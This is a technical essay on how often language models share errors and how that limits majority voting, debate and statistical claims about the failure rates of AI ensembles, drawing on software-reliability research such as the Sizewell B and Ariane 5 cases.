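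The surest way to find how often models fail together is to count the cases. Elliot Kim and colleagues did this in a simulated job market where each firm used a model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the 20 firms used language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, so their rejections weren't necessarily errors.

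### Do better models share more errors?

The two leaderboard studies found that more accurate models have more similar errors. If so, progress in AI would make each model more reliable but reduce the benefit of adding another. But Nogueira and colleagues found that, among their 12 models for writing code, the strongest had the least correlated failures.

More recent evidence from model judges mostly supports the leaderboard studies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), panels of models chose the better of two responses. On one dataset, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The average between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was 0.07. On the second dataset, a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models still shared more errors than the open-weight judges, but a panel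 of Gemini models shared about as many.

The figure of 0.07 suggests that models share errors when their abilities are similar, not only when they are high. The Hugging Face regression also suggests this. Its separate effects of accuracy disappeared when Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer as a share of the questions that at least one got wrong. A pair of strong models and a pair of weak ones each scored about 26%, and a mixed pair about 22%. This does not refute the trend, because the chance level of this measure falls as models improve. If two models fail independently with probability f, both are wrong on f/(2 − f) of the questions that at least one gets wrong. That is 43% when f is 0.6 but only 5% when f is 0.1, so 26% is higher relative to chance for the strong pair. On HELM, strong pairs scored higher than weak ones even on this measure.

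Differences in ability may also explain part of the result for code. Suppose a strong program fails one of ten tests and a weak program fails five, including that one. The strong program's only failure is shared, but the pair scores 1.0 standard deviation above chance on Nogueira and colleagues' scale. Two weak programs that fail the same five tests score 3.0, as do two strong programs that fail the same single test. A strong model compared mostly with weaker ones will therefore have a low average score even when they share all its failures.

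Faulty answer keys could produce the opposite bias in multiple-choice tests. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and capable models choose the truly correct option on those. Suppose also that any two models choose the same wrong option on 40% of the other questions they both miss. Two strong models that were both marked wrong on 6% of questions would give the same answer on 60% of them, since (2 + 0.4 × 4)/6 = 0.6. Two weaker models that were both marked wrong on 30% would give the same answer on at most 44% of them. Better models would then appear to share more errors, although their real mistakes matched no more often.

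Bradley found some evidence of this. On seven MMLU-Pro questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. Six of the seven questions had a wrong key or more than one correct option. But on most of the 160 questions that all 37 models missed, their answers were more divided, so near-unanimous errors are too rare to show that faulty keys explain the whole trend. Programming tests should have fewer such faults when researchers check them against working solutions, which may be one reason the code study found a different pattern.

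A preference for certain answer letters is a less likely explanation for why better models make more similar errors. Ali (2026, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*) rotated the options for 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, followed the letter instead of the question. That pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The preference mattered mostly when models were guessing, so it should make weak models look more alike and hide the trend instead of creating it. Question difficulty is a more serious possibility because better models fail mainly on harder questions, though Goel and colleagues found only slightly higher similarity on the hardest ones.

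Models don't need to be highly capable to share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The average errors of two models on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were no more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

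The same experiment tested conditional independence. Once the question and the model were fixed, correlations between repeated estimates were between −0.01 and 0.03, close to the zero that the theory assumes. More repeats would therefore only bring the group closer to an average that was wrong.

The leaderboard studies and the code study may both be right, because they measured different things. Strong models could fail the same programming tests less often than weak ones and still choose the same wrong option when they both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Deciding between these explanations would take several equally strong models, tasks with checked answers, and separate counts of coincident failures and shared wrong answers.

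Most of the evidence for the trend also comes from older models. The data of Elliot Kim and colleagues end with models from late 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, and Goel and colleagues used open models from about the same time. The text-compression study used newer models, as did *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but both were designed to answer other questions. None of these studies included a leading model released after September 2026.

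## Question difficulty and the limit it sets on voting

The leaderboard studies found that language models make the same mistakes more often than their accuracies predict. But those predictions assume that every question in a test is equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that much of the finding depends on this assumption. As in the Eckhardt–Lee model, differences in difficulty alone can make models fail together. The paper reanalyses data from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Garg also co-wrote.

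### Adding difficulty to the baseline

Exam designers account for difficulty with item response theory, which gives each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. In the version that Jo and colleagues use, a model with ability s answers a question correctly with probability

P(correct) = Φ(as + d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A higher d means an easier question, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. For a given question, the theory assumes that models succeed or fail independently. It is therefore a special case of the Eckhardt–Lee model, and averaging the chance of failure over the models' abilities gives θ(x).

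Suppose two models both have ability 1, and a = 1 for every question. Each model fails with probability 0.067 on an easy question with d = 0.5, and with probability 0.5 on a hard one with d = −1. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, each model is wrong on 28.3% of them. A baseline that uses only this figure predicts that both will be wrong on 8.0% of questions, while the item response baseline predicts 12.7%. If both are actually wrong on 12.7%, only the first baseline indicates shared errors.

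Jo and colleagues fitted the theory to answers from HELM and Hugging Face. They treated each answer option as a separate item, which turned each HELM question into four items. A tempting wrong option then counts as a hard item, so the baseline also accounts for models choosing the same wrong option. They subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured how strongly the remainders correlated between models.

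With d fixed at zero for every item, the correlations were slightly higher than under the earlier studies' baselines. When d could vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Using a similar baseline, Ali found little excess correlation among 24 models. When Ali gave a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly under all four orderings of the options, the remaining excess correlation was barely significant. It disappeared when Ali dropped one model from each of two pairs of near-identical releases, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But the test could miss moderate effects. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the first only about a fifth of the time.

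*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that pairs of models with different pretraining lineages agreed on errors 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.0% for pairs with the same lineage. This also fits the idea that the questions themselves cause much of the agreement.

### How the choice of models changes the estimate

Researchers usually have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide similarity between the models. With only two equally accurate models, questions that both fail look hard and questions that both get right look easy, so difficulty explains every agreement. That leaves only the disagreements unexplained, and the models appear negatively correlated even if one is a slightly altered copy of the other.

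Jo and colleagues demonstrated a milder form of this problem. When they analysed only the OpenAI models on HELM, those models appeared almost unrelated, but the same models looked increasingly alike as they added models from other companies.

They repeated the exercise with 57 classifiers trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which seemed unrelated when analysed without the others. The forests' similarity appeared only after they added other types of classifier and 25 artificial ones with random errors. Similarity is therefore hardest to detect when all the available models are similar.

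A sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any dependence between models' failures. Suppose two models always fail together, on 10% of questions. An analyst can divide the questions into one type that both models always fail and another that both always get right. Within each type the outcome is certain, so the failures are trivially independent. Jo and colleagues prove that such a division exists for any number of models, m, and needs at most 2ᵐ types of question. On both leaderboards, the remaining correlations fell toward zero as the researchers gave each model more separate abilities.

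Jo and colleagues therefore recommend deciding on theoretical grounds which kinds of agreement to expect, then checking the result against several baselines and a varied set of models. On the HELM leaderboard, a single ability described the models well, but the models may be too alike to reveal anything more. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models share some errors that question difficulty does not explain.

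Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty did not significantly confound their trend, because similarity rose only slightly on the questions that the fewest models answered correctly. But their averages combined models of all accuracies, so they don't show whether the trend persists among equally difficult questions.

### Zero excess correlation and almost no gain

Knowing whether models are similar in ways that question difficulty doesn't explain helps to find out why they fail together. But an ensemble's reliability depends on how often they fail together, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether the question was hard for every model or the models shared a flaw.

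Suppose 95% of models fail on one question in ten, and 1% fail on each of the others. On any given question, the models fail independently, so their failures show no excess correlation over a baseline that accounts for difficulty. A single model is wrong on 10.4% of questions, and a majority vote of three models is wrong on 10.0%. If failures were independent over all questions, the vote would be wrong on 3.0%. Adding more models leaves the error at about 10%, because most models get the same tenth of the questions wrong.

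The next table compares this case with one where every question is equally hard for models in general, but the two models used are near copies of each other.

| | Some questions hard for all models | Two near copies |
|---|---|---|
| One model wrong | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Both models wrong | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Correlation of errors, allowing only for accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Correlation of errors, allowing for difficulty too | 0 | 0.85 |
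| Both wrong after replacing one with an unrelated model | 9.0% | 1.1% |

Both pairs are equally unreliable, but replacing one model with a different one would improve only the second pair. Excess correlation can therefore help a developer decide what to change, but it does not measure how often the current system fails.

Even if the models' failures show no excess correlation after accounting for question difficulty, shared training data could still be making them fail together. Item response theory estimates how hard a question is for the models in the sample, so a question that every model fails because of a gap in public text gets a high difficulty estimate. Comparing the models with people who learned from other sources could help to separate these gaps from questions that are hard in themselves.

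### What thirty estimates are worth

Carolina Fortuna and Blaž Bertalanič measured how question difficulty affects repeated answers in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, their November 2026 study of rough estimates. They asked 15 open-weight models questions such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The main set had 529 questions, and the models gave 2.5 million answers before seeing one another's.

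The study measures error in orders of magnitude, as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate minus that of the true value. An error of 1 means the estimate was ten times too high. For one model, the error of answer k to question j has three parts:

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c_j is its average error on question j minus μ, and u_jk is the random variation in one answer. A is the variance of c_j across questions, and B is the average variance of u_jk within a question.

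Averaging N answers to the same question leaves μ and c_j unchanged, because every answer contains them. Since the random parts are independent, their average has variance B/N. The expected squared error is therefore

μ² + A + B/N

and no number of repeats can bring it below μ² + A. The share of the variance that all answers to a question have in common is

ρ = A/(A + B)

This is also the correlation, across questions, between two answers from the same model.

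The *effective number* n is the number of fully independent answers whose average would have the same variance. It satisfies (A + B)/n = A + B/N. Dividing by A + B gives 1/n = ρ + (1 − ρ)/N, and therefore

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the effective number is N. If ρ is 1, the effective number is 1, however large N is. For values of ρ in between, it cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Answers from the same model had a median correlation (ρ) of 0.906, so thirty of them were equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591, so thirty of them were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers.

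Averaging thirty answers reduced a model's typical error by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. These figures use absolute errors capped at five orders of magnitude, so they do not follow directly from the effective number. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced the error by 74% to 79%.

All 15 models shared a tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. For a typical model, the switch came at roughly a million. Below a million, every model erred upward on average, so any weighted average of them would too. But this pattern explained only a median of 17% of the variance in question-level errors, and a straight-line correction for it left the question-level variance almost unchanged.

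Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy and compared the mixture with teams of five answers from a single member. The mixture's error was 6.6% lower than the average for those teams, but its advantage over the best member's team was too small to distinguish from zero. They also tried all 4,928 combinations of two to five models. Nearly all did better than the average of their members' teams, but none was significantly better than a team of answers from the most accurate model. Among combinations of five, accuracy depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were and hardly at all on how correlated their errors were.

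More varied answers do not by themselves make a team much more accurate. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of answers but changed a team's error by at most about 1%.

These results come from models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off, so they may not apply to leading models. Rough estimation also depends heavily on a few assumptions, which a model may repeat in every attempt. Answers varied more on a set of 15 questions about counting objects in containers, with a median ρ of 0.76. One model reduced its error on these questions by 21.7%, but the median reduction was only 2.1%.

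### From averages to votes

The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies, but it does not give the chance that a majority is wrong. In the first Eckhardt–Lee example, θ is 0.4 on the hard demands, ρ is 0.32, and the effective number never exceeds about 3.2. If θ is 0.6 on those demands instead, the effective number levels off just below 2. Large votes succeed in the first case and do harm in the second, but whether θ is above or below one half cannot be determined from ρ.

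The formula can still reveal a badly balanced panel. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies it to ensembles of models that interpret images and text. If the errors of five models from one family have a correlation of 0.9, their votes are worth about 1.1 independent votes but count as five. Giving each family one vote can correct this. The correction works best when families differ in size and each is more likely to be right than wrong, and it has no advantage when all families are the same size.

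*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a limit for votes under a particular assumption about difficulty. Each model has a score made up of a shared random part and a private one, and it fails when the score falls below a threshold. If every model has accuracy α and any two scores have correlation r, the error of a very large vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√r)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For models that are right 80% of the time, the limit is 11.7% when r is 0.5 and 17.3% when r is 0.8. Real limits may be higher, since a similar model with one shared factor underestimated how often leading models all fail together.

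### Votes among different models

Donghwan Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every trio of 30 models on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro. The majority vote was more accurate than the trio's best member in only 10% of the 4,060 trios. This comparison favors the best member, whose score may be partly luck on those questions. When Kim used half of the questions to choose the best member and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of trios.

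In every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong. Kim's questions were somewhat easier than average because the study kept only those to which all 30 models gave a readable answer. Less selective versions of the analysis led to similar conclusions.

Kim also found that measures of diversity can mislead anyone choosing voters. For two models,

average error rate = rate of joint failure + ½ × rate at which exactly one is wrong

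because a joint failure contains two errors and a disagreement contains one. If two pairs have the same average accuracy, the pair that disagrees more must fail together less. Across models of different ability, however, frequent disagreement is often just a sign that some are weak. In the raw data, trios that disagreed more gained less from voting. After Kim allowed for the members' accuracy, trios with more joint failures gained less. But this relationship was much weaker on hard questions, and it was little better than chance at predicting which trios would beat their best member.

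Larger panels can also be less accurate than their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If errors were independent, a majority vote among 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time.

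When the members are about equally good, voting is less likely to hurt, but the gain can be tiny. *SLMJury* tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from its five best judges. The juries scored between 88.8% and 89.6%, and the best one beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points at three times the cost.

### When voting helps

Experiments that repeat one model's answers often report larger gains from voting, partly because there is no stronger member to compare the vote with. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a vote among five answers from the same model with several forms of debate. The table shows accuracy on some of the paper's tests. In the debate shown, each copy of the model read all the others' answers before revising its own.

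| Test | One answer | Vote of five | Two rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Average of all seven tests | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% |
| Average of all seven, second model | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

The first five rows are for Qwen2.5-7B and the last is for Llama-3.1-8B.

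Voting did well on arithmetic because the model's mistakes varied from one attempt to the next. If each answer had the same 18.6% chance of being wrong on every question, a strict majority of five would be right about 95% of the time. The actual vote did better than that, probably because it took the most common answer and different mistakes rarely produced the same wrong number. On professional medicine, voting added less than a percentage point, so the model must have repeated most of its mistakes.

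Thirty estimates gained so little because most of their error was the same in every attempt. Choi and colleagues prove that a vote over enough answers from one model will almost always be right if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. The right answer can therefore win even when its probability is below one half, as with scattered errors in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

A developer can check for this condition by asking a model the same questions several times and comparing its most common answer to each question with a trusted answer key. If single answers are often wrong but the most common answer is usually right, repeating the question is worthwhile. If the model gives the same wrong answer each time, the system needs a different model or more information.

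As with the Knight–Leveson programs, voting can also be worthwhile when it doesn't beat the best member, because it protects a developer who cannot tell which member is best.

### Debate

In a debate, each model reads the others' answers and can change its own, in the hope that a model with a good argument will persuade the rest. Reading each other's answers also makes the models' errors dependent, so a final vote is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

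Choi and colleagues use a simple model to explain why debate may not help on average. Suppose each agent's belief is like an urn with six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly with probability 0.6. Each agent then reads five answers from agents with the same beliefs and adds a matching ball for each. On average, three answers are right and two are wrong, so nine of the fifteen balls are now for the right answer, which is again 0.6. Some debates move toward the truth and others away from it, but the expected belief does not change, so the process is a martingale. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy also stayed nearly constant from round to round.

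The model leaves out the content of the arguments. If a correct solution is easier to recognize than to find, correct agents should persuade others more often than wrong ones, and the average should rise. The common-sense and medical results in the table are small gains of this kind. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, the best debates on professional medicine reached 84.2%, against 82.4% for a vote, but the vote still did better on mathematics.

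Fortuna and Bertalanič found that debate made agents agree much more closely but barely improved their accuracy. After two rounds of revision in teams of five, the typical spread within a team had fallen by 93%, while the variance of the question-level error had changed by less than 1%. The close agreement would therefore have misled a user who took it as a sign of confidence. The debating teams' error was 2.1% lower than that of a single answer, at fifteen times the cost, and agents that revised their work without seeing the others' answers improved at least as much.

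That result covers only teams of identical models. A software fault caused some agents to see misread versions of their teammates' numbers. Excluding the affected teams did not change the main result for identical models, but it removed the evidence that debate harmed mixed teams. The study therefore draws no conclusion about debate between different models.

Shared errors may survive debate because models readily accept them. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave twelve models suggested answers from outside sources in more than ten million trials. The models accepted a wrong answer more readily if they were already likely to make that mistake. On some logic problems, models adopted between 93% and 100% of the invalid answers they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. These results suggest that a second model with the same weakness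 can reinforce an error instead of correcting it, although the trials were not full debates.

Debate between different models has had better results elsewhere. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once before giving their final answers. They did better than the single-model baselines in 19 of 21 settings, with an average improvement of 7.05%. Models from different developers may contain different information about a culture, which would make their feedback more useful. However, some models gained more from self-reflection than from debate, and a third model's ruling was better than the debaters' final answers in only 11 of the 21 settings.

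Choi and colleagues estimated how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned a correct answer. They used the answer key to lock in each correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy to between 82% and 84%, compared with 76.9% for voting. They also tried a method that doesn't need the key, in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority. It improved on ordinary debate but was slightly less accurate than voting on the agents' initial answers.

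## Estimating the failure probability of an ensemble

Benchmark studies show that language models share many errors, but these studies don't give a failure probability for any particular ensemble. A developer who needs that probability has to test the ensemble on the kinds of demands it will face, or settle for a bound.

### What the members' own failure rates guarantee

A one-out-of-two system cannot fail more often than its better member. If one model misses 1% of dangerous requests and another misses 1.5%, the pair misses at most 1%, however strongly their failures are correlated. A majority vote of three fails with a probability of at most half the sum of its members' failure probabilities, because at least two members must fail for the vote to fail. If three models are each wrong on 1% of demands, their majority vote is wrong on at most 1.5%.

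The simple bound for a pair allows for no benefit from the second model. Littlewood and colleagues tighten it by sorting demands into classes. Within each class, the pair is at least as reliable as whichever member is better there. Suppose half of all demands are in English and half in French. Model A is wrong on 0.1% of the English demands and 2% of the French ones, and model B is the reverse. Each is wrong on 1.05% overall, so the simple bound is 1.05%. But the better model in each language is wrong on only 0.1% of the demands in that language, so the pair fails on at most 0.1% of all demands. If the same model were better in both languages, sorting the demands would not tighten the bound.

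The classes also give an optimistic estimate of 0.002% of demands, the rate at which the pair would fail if the two models failed independently within each language. Littlewood and colleagues expect failures within a class to be positively dependent in most cases, because some demands in it are harder than others. The true rate in this example therefore probably lies between 0.002% and 0.1%.

Adding a second version can also lower the failure probability that an assessor can claim with high confidence by more than it lowers the average. In a hypothetical example from the same review, a second version halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005. But the failure probability that the assessor can claim with 99% confidence falls from 0.01 to 0.001, because the second version protects against an unusually bad first one.

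### Counting joint failures

The direct method is to run both members on demands sampled from actual use and count how often both fail. The count reflects dependence between them, whatever its cause. If both fail on a demand with probability p, the chance of seeing no joint failure in n independent demands is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who sees no joint failures can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n.

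To claim with 95% confidence that an ensemble fails jointly no more than once in a million demands, testers need about three million demands without a joint failure, each correctly judged. For 99% confidence the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6, so Littlewood and colleagues give 4,600 failure-free demands for a claim of one in a thousand and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the main protection software of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. If one joint failure occurs in n demands, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability rises from 3/n to 4.7/n, and if two occur it rises to 6.3/n.

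Suppose testers run two models on the same 10,000 demands, and the first fails on 100 and the second on 150. The table shows what they could conclude from different numbers of joint failures, with rates given in failures per million demands.

| Demands on which both failed | Product of the single rates | Direct estimate | 95% upper bound from joint failures | 95% upper bound from the better model alone |
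|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0 | 300 | 11,800 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 | 630 | 11,800 |
| 30 | 150 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 11,800 |
| 100 | 150 | 10,000 | 11,800 | 11,800 |

The product is the same in every row because it ignores the joint failures. When there are 30 joint failures, the product is 20 times lower than the direct estimate. When there are none, neither the direct estimate of 0 nor the product of 150 is a safe claim. Two independent models would have no joint failures in 22% of such tests, so this result cannot show that the pair fails together less often than independent models would. It suggests that joint failures are at most twice as common as independence predicts.

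The same test is much less informative for better models. If each model fails once in a thousand demands, the product of their failure probabilities is one in a million. But 10,000 demands without a joint failure support only the claim that the pair's joint failure probability is at most 300 in a million. Making both models ten times more reliable reduces the product by a factor of 100, so confirming it takes 100 times as many demands.

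The ensemble also has to be considerably more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. A pair that fails on average once in a million demands has only a 5% chance of completing three million without a failure, while a pair ten times as reliable has a 74% chance. The developer should also choose the ensemble before the test. Among 20 ensembles that each fail with probability 3/n per demand, one on average will pass a test of n demands, and reporting only that one would be misleading.

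Testers who know how often each model failed alone may be able to use that information, along with the number of joint failures, to assess the pair. Littlewood and colleagues explored Bayesian methods that start from an assessor's beliefs about all these rates and update them with the test results. Under one common mathematical form for the starting beliefs, the individual failures did not change the conclusion about the pair. Other forms gave different answers, but none of the simplified ones worked in every situation. Any extra confidence from the individual failures therefore depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

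Judging answers can take far more effort than generating them. At one minute per answer, judging the answers to three million demands would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. Checking only the answers on which the models disagree would take less time, but testers would miss the cases where all the models give the same wrong answer.

### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

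Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take for an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

Extrapolating from the debugging process doesn't avoid the problem. Engineers can record how a program's failure rate falls as they remove faults and predict its future rate from the trend. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* applies this method to a program that processes ten inputs a second. On that trend, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

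The assumption of independence, which appears to make all this testing unnecessary, can account for nearly all of an ensemble's apparent reliability. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that vote once a second, each failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that the vote fails within an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, the same failure rates are compatible with any probability from zero to about one in a hundred.

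Even a very long test can make the assumption of independence look justified when it is false. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, testers would probably see no joint failure in 100 years, although the system's true failure rate is more than 300 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

Many uses of AI models can tolerate failure rates far above one in a billion, and a developer can run many tests in parallel. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly but processes them quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall from more than a million years to 1.3 years. But they warn that systems that receive inputs slowly usually take longer to process each one, and that judging an answer can take longer than producing it.

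Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheaper computing now lets testers simulate very large numbers of demands, so confidence depends more on whether the test equipment and the method of judging answers can be trusted. Requirements have also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for Sizewell B. Showing the stricter rate by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free demands.

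### The beta factor

Hardware engineers who cannot measure joint failures often assume that a fixed share of each component's failures, called β, will affect all the components at once. If each component fails with probability q, the model gives approximately

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

The first term covers failures with a common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the result is about 0.0011, eleven times the product rule's value. Almost all of it comes from the first term, so a percentage error in β produces nearly the same percentage error in the result.

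Engineers estimate β from failure records or by scoring a system's defences, such as the separation between components. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) describe a scheme in which an engineer scores 19 defences from 0 (strong) to 1 (absent) and multiplies the scores to get β. If 18 defences score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, β is only 0.083, even though the 18 are almost absent. Shorthill and colleagues prefer a method that adds scores, and raise its upper limit on β from 0.3 for hardware to 0.999 for software, because redundant components often run identical code.

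An Ariane 5 rocket that exploded in 1996 illustrates the extreme case. As Mastin (2015) recounts in *Component Diversity and Minimizing Multiple Failures*, its guidance computer shut down after producing a number too large to process. The backup computer was a replica, so it shut down for the same reason.

Mastin also notes that β is hard to determine without enough data, and Shorthill and colleagues report that far less data exists for software than for hardware. For two AI models, β is roughly the share of one model's failures that the other also makes. Estimating β properly therefore requires the joint test that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

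No default value of β would be safe either. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, a second version failed on about 1.8% of the demands on which a first had failed, while Machida's random forest misread three quarters of the digits that the neural network misread. β also changes as models improve. In the first Eckhardt–Lee example, eliminating every failure on ordinary demands raises β from about 0.32 to 0.4, so a figure from an older pair of models could be too low for a newer pair. When three members vote, the basic model also omits common causes that affect only two of them.

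### A checker that may be perfect

Butler and Finelli saw one possible way forward, a formula that gives the system's failure probability from quantities that a moderate amount of testing can establish. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, provide something close to this for a special kind of pair. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail. Channel B is so simple that it may have no faults at all, and they call it perfect if it would never fail, however long it ran. If p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect, then

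P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The pair cannot fail if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, the proof assumes the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. The pair then fails only when B is imperfect and A fails on the current demand. These two events are independent when p_A and p_B are known. A's failure suggests that the current demand is hard, but whether B has any fault was settled before that demand arrived. The product rule does not hold for two ordinary models because both of their failures depend on the same demand.

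The idea came from Sizewell B. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. Its required failure probability was one in a thousand. The backup is a much simpler hard-wired system. If assessors put the chance of a design fault in the backup at 1%, the probability that both systems fail is at most one in 100,000.

That figure averages two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that the pair will never fail and a 1% chance that it will fail as often as once in a thousand demands. Over a million demands, the most likely number of failures is zero, but there is a small chance of about a thousand.

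The value of p_B is a judgement, but evidence can support it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand credible for a formally verified channel, which is one that developers have mathematically proved meets its specification. Some doubt remains because the specification or the proof tools may be wrong. If B fails even once during final testing, the developers can no longer claim that it is perfect and have to replace it.

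Doubts about the two channels can also be connected. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the chance of a fault common to both channels, which gives a bound of about C + p_A × p_B. If C is one in 100,000, the bound in the example doubles to two in 100,000. They think assessors may find it hard to justify a smaller C, in which case improving either channel further would help little.

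Another rule avoids assuming that the doubts about p_A and p_B are independent. It multiplies the two bounds and adds the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below one in ten thousand, and 90% confident of the same for p_B, has doubts of 5% and 10%, and so can be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

A second large language model cannot serve as B. It will almost certainly be wrong on some demand, so p_B is practically 1 and the bound is just p_A, which already follows from the members' own failure rates. Making the second model more accurate does not tighten the bound, because p_B depends only on the chance that it never fails.

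A short program that checks one exact property is a better candidate. Suppose a model prepares payments and a checker blocks any above a fixed limit. If the model exceeds the limit once in a thousand payments and the checker has a 1% chance of being faulty, the probability that a payment is over the limit and gets through is at most one in 100,000. But the checker will not block a smaller payment to the wrong person. This approach works when developers can define the dangerous outcome precisely, which they can do for a payment limit but not for bad medical advice.

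A checker can also do harm by intervening when it shouldn't. In 1997 an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor on the aircraft treated roll rates that high as impossible and the data as faulty, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have prevented the reset.

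### What a tested failure rate assumes

A failure rate measured on sampled demands applies only while the demand profile stays the same. In the first Eckhardt–Lee example, 1% of demands are hard and a pair fails on about 0.16% of all demands. If the share of hard demands rises to 5%, the pair's failure rate rises to 0.8%, although neither version has changed. A developer who has measured joint failures for each class of demand can recalculate the overall rate when the mix of classes changes, but not when the demands within a class become harder.

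The demands also have to be independent. Asking a thousand questions ten times each does not produce 10,000 independent demands. If repeated results on a question have a correlation of 0.9, ten repeats are equivalent to 1.1 independent demands under the effective-number formula, and the whole test is equivalent to about 1,100. Answers within a conversation are also dependent, because an early mistake can affect every later answer. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating a long period of operation, such as a whole flight, as one demand. By the same reasoning, a claim about conversations needs a sample of separate conversations.

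The models must stay the same as well. Littlewood and colleagues consider it prudent to treat a changed program as new and count only the failure-free demands since the change, because even a small correction can introduce a serious fault. For an AI ensemble, a new release of one model or a change in its standing instructions would restart the count. If developers use the test failures to improve the models, they also need new test questions, since the old ones no longer show how the ensemble handles demands it has not seen.

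Finally, the labels have to be correct. If the people judging the answers overlook half of the joint failures, the true failure rate could be twice the calculated bound. The risk is greatest when another language model judges the answers, because it may make the same mistakes as the ensemble.

### When someone chooses the inputs

Inputs that are rare in ordinary use contribute almost nothing to an ensemble's failure probability, and inputs that never occur in ordinary use contribute nothing. An attacker can still choose any of these inputs to make the system fail.

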